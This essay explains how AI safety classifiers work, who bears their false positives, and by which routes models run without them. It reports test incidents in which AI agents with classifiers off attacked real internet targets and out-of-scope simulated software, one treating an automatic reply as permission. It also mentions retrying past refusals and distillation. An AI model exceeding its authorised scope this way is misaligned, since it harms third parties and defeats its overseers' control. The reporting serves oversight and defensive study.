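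Silent interference also makes false positives harder for Anthropic to find, because users can't report a safeguard's mistake if they don't know it has acted. Testers can count refusals and fallbacks, but they can't easily tell deliberately weakened answers from the model's ordinary failures. Critics in the open-source community objected that this made it impossible to evaluate the model objectively.

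Anthropic admitted that it had underestimated how much transparency users needed. The revised system card describes the visible fallback that replaced the safeguard. The fallback may flag just as many harmless requests, but users can now see when it does.

### Who bears the errors

A low average flag rate can hide a much higher rate for a small group of users. Suppose a classifier flags 500 of a million queries, and biologists send 1% of the queries but receive half of the flags. Their flag rate is 2.5% (250 of 10,000), while everyone else's is about 0.025%. A biologist who sends 40 queries a day would be blocked about once a day, while another user who sends as many would be blocked about once every 100 days.

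Anthropic expected the 0.03% of traffic affected by the silent safeguard to come mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations together sent 0.1% of all traffic, the safeguard would have weakened the answers to as many as 30% of their requests. They may well be heavier users than average, which would make the share smaller, but it would still be far above 0.03%.

The words people use to describe themselves can also trigger errors. In Hartmann and colleagues' 2024 tests, group names caused errors in moderation services. A gay teenager who asks a chatbot how to come out to his parents can hardly avoid the word "gay", so his harmless question runs a greater risk of being blocked than a classmate's question about how to tell his parents about a bad grade.

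A classifier's error rates can vary by language. Llama Guard 4, for example, flagged a larger share of both harmless and harmful answers in English than in the other languages Meta tested. With the same threshold for every language, it would block more harmless answers in English and let through more harmful ones in the other languages.

An operator can look for such differences by calculating recall and the false positive rate separately for each language, profession or other group. This requires labelled examples from every group, and a random sample contains few from small groups. If an operator reviews 1,000 random harmless messages and 1% come from biologists, it has only ten messages for estimating how often the classifier wrongly flags biologists. If the classifier wrongly flags 2.5% of biologists' harmless messages, there is about a 78% chance that it flagged none of these ten, and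 the operator would see no sign of a problem. To measure the rate reliably, the operator would have to deliberately collect several hundred harmless messages from biologists.

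## When does the same model run without its classifiers?

If Fable 5's classifiers block a biologist's question, she could still get an answer from the main model through a route without the biology classifier. Whether such a route exists, and who can use it, depends on who controls the classifier.

| Route | Who controls the classifier | Can the main model run without it? |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own app | The company that runs the main model | No |
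| API or third-party cloud | The company controls its own classifiers, and the developer controls any extra ones | Only without the extra ones |
| Vetted access | The company, which decides for each customer | Yes, for approved subjects |
| Internal use and testing | The company, or an outside tester with its permission | Yes |
| Downloaded weights | Whoever runs the model | Yes |
| Stolen weights | Whoever holds the copy | Yes |

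### Apps, APIs and clouds

A moderation endpoint protects only the applications that call it. If two companies build homework apps on the same OpenAI model and only one calls the endpoint, nobody scores what the other app's pupils write or read. A voice app that calls the endpoint still needs an extra step, because OpenAI's moderation model doesn't classify audio.

A developer who skips the endpoint still gets a filtered model, because OpenAI runs its own safeguards. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks GPT-5.5 for a program that demonstrates a published software flaw. The user may get only a notice that the chat "was flagged for possible cybersecurity risk".

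Anthropic likewise keeps classifiers on Fable 5 in its apps, in its API and on Amazon's cloud, but a flag has different effects:

| Route to Fable 5 | What happens after a flag |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's apps | An Opus model answers automatically, and the app tells the user |
| Anthropic's API | The developer receives a refusal, unless they have set up a fallback |
| Amazon Bedrock | The developer receives a refusal and has to arrange any retry in their own software |

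AWS, Amazon's cloud business, says Fable 5 on Bedrock includes classifiers that block some cybersecurity and biology requests. At launch, Anthropic did not offer its automatic API fallback on Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. It has since added the feature to one version of its Google Cloud service.

On all three routes, Fable 5 doesn't complete the flagged answer, so choosing the API over the app doesn't get around the classifiers. The API reports a refusal as a successful response, so a developer who watches only for errors won't notice it, and users may see a blank message. AWS tells developers to plan for refusals with the newer Fable 5.1, because its refusal rates are "materially higher" than those of earlier Claude models.

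If a developer sets up a fallback, one flag can also affect later messages. Anthropic's API records which model took over, keeps that record for about an hour, and normally sends the rest of the conversation straight to that model. This avoids paying for repeated refusals, but it also sends harmless follow-up questions to the weaker model.

The same model can have different classifiers depending on which service people use to reach it. When Anthropic updated its biology classifier in August 2026, it released the new version on its own apps and API first, and listed the Amazon, Google and Microsoft services as still to follow. For a time, Fable 5 might have answered a question about lab results in Anthropic's app while the older classifier blocked the same question on Amazon Bedrock.

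### Vetted users

Anthropic provides Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies through Project Glasswing, a programme it runs with the US government. The first users were organisations that already had the earlier Mythos Preview. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* reports that Anthropic planned to let other security organisations apply, but that its product head, Dianne Penn, said at launch that there was no clear timeline.

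Anthropic's launch post describes Mythos 5 as the same model as Fable 5 with the cyber safeguards lifted, which suggests that the biology classifiers stay on. But its developer guide, *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, says that Mythos 5 doesn't include Fable 5's classifiers at all. Security partners may therefore have fewer restrictions than the launch post implies.

In June, Anthropic planned a biology programme that would give a small number of life scientists Fable 5 without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cyber safeguards still on. A vaccine researcher in the programme could ask about growing a virus but not about writing an exploit.

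At launch, Anthropic kept customers' data for 30 days, even when they reached the models through another company's cloud. A security firm that used Mythos 5 to examine a client's confidential code therefore left a copy with Anthropic. Anthropic said it would log every time a person looked at the data and delete it after 30 days in almost all cases.

OpenAI began its programme as OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* and now runs it under the name Daybreak, with two levels of approval. Individuals can apply for Daybreak Blue, which covers defensive work such as analysing malware and checking patches. Daybreak Red is for advanced security assessments, and only businesses and other organisations can get it, apart from some exceptions. OpenAI requires stricter approval for its newer and more capable models:

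| Models | No approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
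| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

Approval has no effect until the customer also switches Daybreak on. Some safeguards remain even then. When OpenAI described the programme in May, it said it would still block vetted defenders from stealing passwords or attacking other people's systems.

Daybreak approval doesn't include "zero data retention", under which OpenAI doesn't keep a customer's prompts and answers. Customers have to request that separately. Those who have it must also set up a feature called Private Safety Processing to use GPT-6 Cyber.

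OpenAI's programme sometimes provides a different model, not just the same one without its classifiers. In May, OpenAI gave the most trusted defenders GPT-5.5-Cyber, which it had trained to be more permissive on security tasks. In OpenAI's example, the user asks for the demonstration program and then for a test of it on a live website. GPT-5.5 with trusted access writes the program but declines the live test, while GPT-5.5-Cyber agrees to both. Because the models' training also differs, comparing them can't isolate the effect of a classifier.

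### Inside companies and test labs

Developers and outside testers switch classifiers off to measure what the model can do without them. A developer's staff may also have access to a model without the public safeguards, though Anthropic, for example, monitors its employees' use of Mythos 5.

The UK's AI Security Institute has permission from developers to disable cyber classifiers for its tests. On 28 July 2026, its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute had told agents to break into simulated networks, and some of them had also targeted real people and organisations on the internet. It had tested seven models in 122 runs, with internet access on and the developers' cyber classifiers off. Investigators found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs:

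| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

That is about 21% of the Mythos 5 runs and 3% of the GPT-5.6 Sol runs. But the runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. One Mythos 5 agent took most of the actions in a single sustained effort.

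In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, and a human maintainer rejected the code. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising", given that the agents had internet access and no cyber classifiers. Those conditions explain why no software stopped the agents, but not fully why they attacked real targets. The institute cites the difficulty of the task and the agent's persistence as factors. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe it had to go beyond the task's scope to solve it. According to OpenAI, the instructions named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not attack, but did not explain how the agents could use the open internet. In some runs, however,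 the agent misbehaved even though it had everything it needed to solve the task as intended.

In September, the institute reported a second test, run entirely inside a simulation. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes the results. With its cyber classifiers off, GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on simulated software outside the scope of the test in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none.

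When the institute rewrote the instructions to limit the scope to the listed local systems, Astra still occasionally completed such an attack. It often sent a request for permission first and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it treated this reply as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. The models may also have detected signs of a simulation and behaved differently than they would on a real network.

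Neither test compared the same models with their classifiers on and off, so the tests show what some models did without cyber classifiers but not how much of it the classifiers would have prevented. The institute says OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block the behaviour it saw in the second test, but it did not measure how often they would succeed.

Repeating the July test with the classifiers on might not answer the question either. The agents' assigned task was itself a cyberattack, so Fable 5's classifiers would probably have flagged many runs before the agent went out of scope. The number of unsanctioned actions would fall, but this would be weak evidence that the classifiers can recognise an agent exceeding its permissions. A better test would give the agents an ordinary programming task that the classifiers allow, with an opportunity to exceed their permissions.

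UK AISI still tests models this way. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) says the institute reported in December that GPT-6.2 Astra, again with its safeguards disabled, had broken into a well-defended simulated company network.

### Downloaded weights

When a company releases a model's weights, whoever runs the model decides whether to use a safety classifier with it. Meta designed its classifier, Llama Guard 4, to accompany its Llama 4 models but offers it as a separate download. A developer can download both and connect them with Meta's example code, or run the chat model alone.

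The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, both in its own app and as downloadable weights. Reporters at *Wired* found that the app sometimes began to answer a politically sensitive question, then deleted the text and displayed an apology. This filter enforced political rules rather than a safety policy, but it worked like any other output check. Copies of R1 that ran outside DeepSeek's services did not have the filter, though the model's training still biased some of its answers.

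Monitoring and limits on users also depend on controlling access to the model, as The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* points out, so they don't reliably carry over to downloaded models. Refusal training carries over because it is in the weights, but it may offer little protection. In tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro, a more recent open model, sometimes refused to reverse-engineer software, but the testers could get past the refusals just by trying again.

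This route matters more when the downloadable models are more capable. UK AISI's *Blog* reports that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. An attacker blocked by the classifiers on a new closed model might therefore have to wait only a few months for an open model with similar abilities. However, UK AISI warns that it can't predict from these results whether open models will match the more recent jumps in ability made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

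Defenders use open models for the same reason. After AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, guardrails on US frontier models hindered the company's analysis of the attack, so it used GLM 5.2 instead, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). The guardrails kept legitimate investigators from using the strongest tools, but they could still do the analysis.

### Stolen weights and distillation

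Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without its classifiers. The public evidence about this risk for Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra is indirect and comes from the companies' assessments and precautions. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) lists stricter isolation and encryption of checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model's weights, among OpenAI's measures for Astra. A thief can't use an encrypted checkpoint without the key. But the company has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so it also has to protect the keys and the computers that run it.

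Distillation copies some of a model's abilities but not its weights. Someone sends the model many questions, collects the answers and trains another model on them. Fable 5 has a classifier to detect such attempts. Anthropic says it had already found large-scale efforts to train competing models in authoritarian countries on Claude's answers. It worries that copying Fable 5 could spread abilities close to those of the best models, and that other companies could release the copies without suitable safeguards.

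The classifiers also limit what a distiller can collect. If every hacking question falls back to an older model, the distiller gets only that model's answers on hacking. But the distilled model could still learn general programming and reasoning from Fable 5's other answers, and its users could apply those skills to hacking without a classifier to block them.

Anthropic's block on requests for the model's internal reasoning presumably also hinders distillation, because written reasoning is useful for training another model. According to Anthropic, ordinary developers can trigger the block if their app asks the model to fill in a field called "reasoning" with every answer. Anthropic recommends asking for a short explanation instead.

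### Can a company enforce classifiers on every route?

A company that hosts its own model can reply that outsiders cannot switch the classifiers off. As long as the weights stay on computers that the company or its partners control, every outside request passes through software the company can configure. UK AISI confirms that the unfiltered models in its July test were not commercially available.

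To make this work, the company has to run its classifiers on every path to the model, including less visible ones. Anthropic's classifiers, for example, also check requests that developers submit in large batches for later processing. The company also has to update the classifiers on every path promptly. The staggered update in August probably did little harm, because the outside clouds kept a stricter classifier for longer. But if the update had fixed a newly discovered jailbreak, attackers could have kept using it wherever the fix had not arrived.

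Anyone who takes over a vetted account also gets its reduced safeguards. OpenAI therefore requires approved users to use phishing-resistant logins, and GPT-6 Cyber accepts API requests only from approved network addresses. A customer could also share access by accident, such as by connecting its approved account to a public help chatbot. OpenAI forbids customers from using Daybreak for outside users, but it still has to detect those who ignore the rule.

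The company also has to notice people who keep trying to get past a classifier. Keeping records of traffic helps, but it conflicts with some customers' need for secrecy. To disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, Anthropic charges for some requests that its classifiers block before the model has written anything, including those in the biology category. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, 10,000 blocked requests of 400 tokens each would cost only $40, so the charge is a weak deterrent for short prompts. The risk of losing the account probably matters more. Anthropic doesn't charge for such early refusals in cybersecurity, presumably because more of them are mistakes.

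Controls on outside routes don't cover a company's own agents or those of a trusted tester. UK AISI concluded from the July incident that capable agents in such settings can cause harm when they go beyond what they are authorised to do. It responded by tightening internet access in its tests and adding monitoring that can block an agent's out-of-scope actions while it is running.
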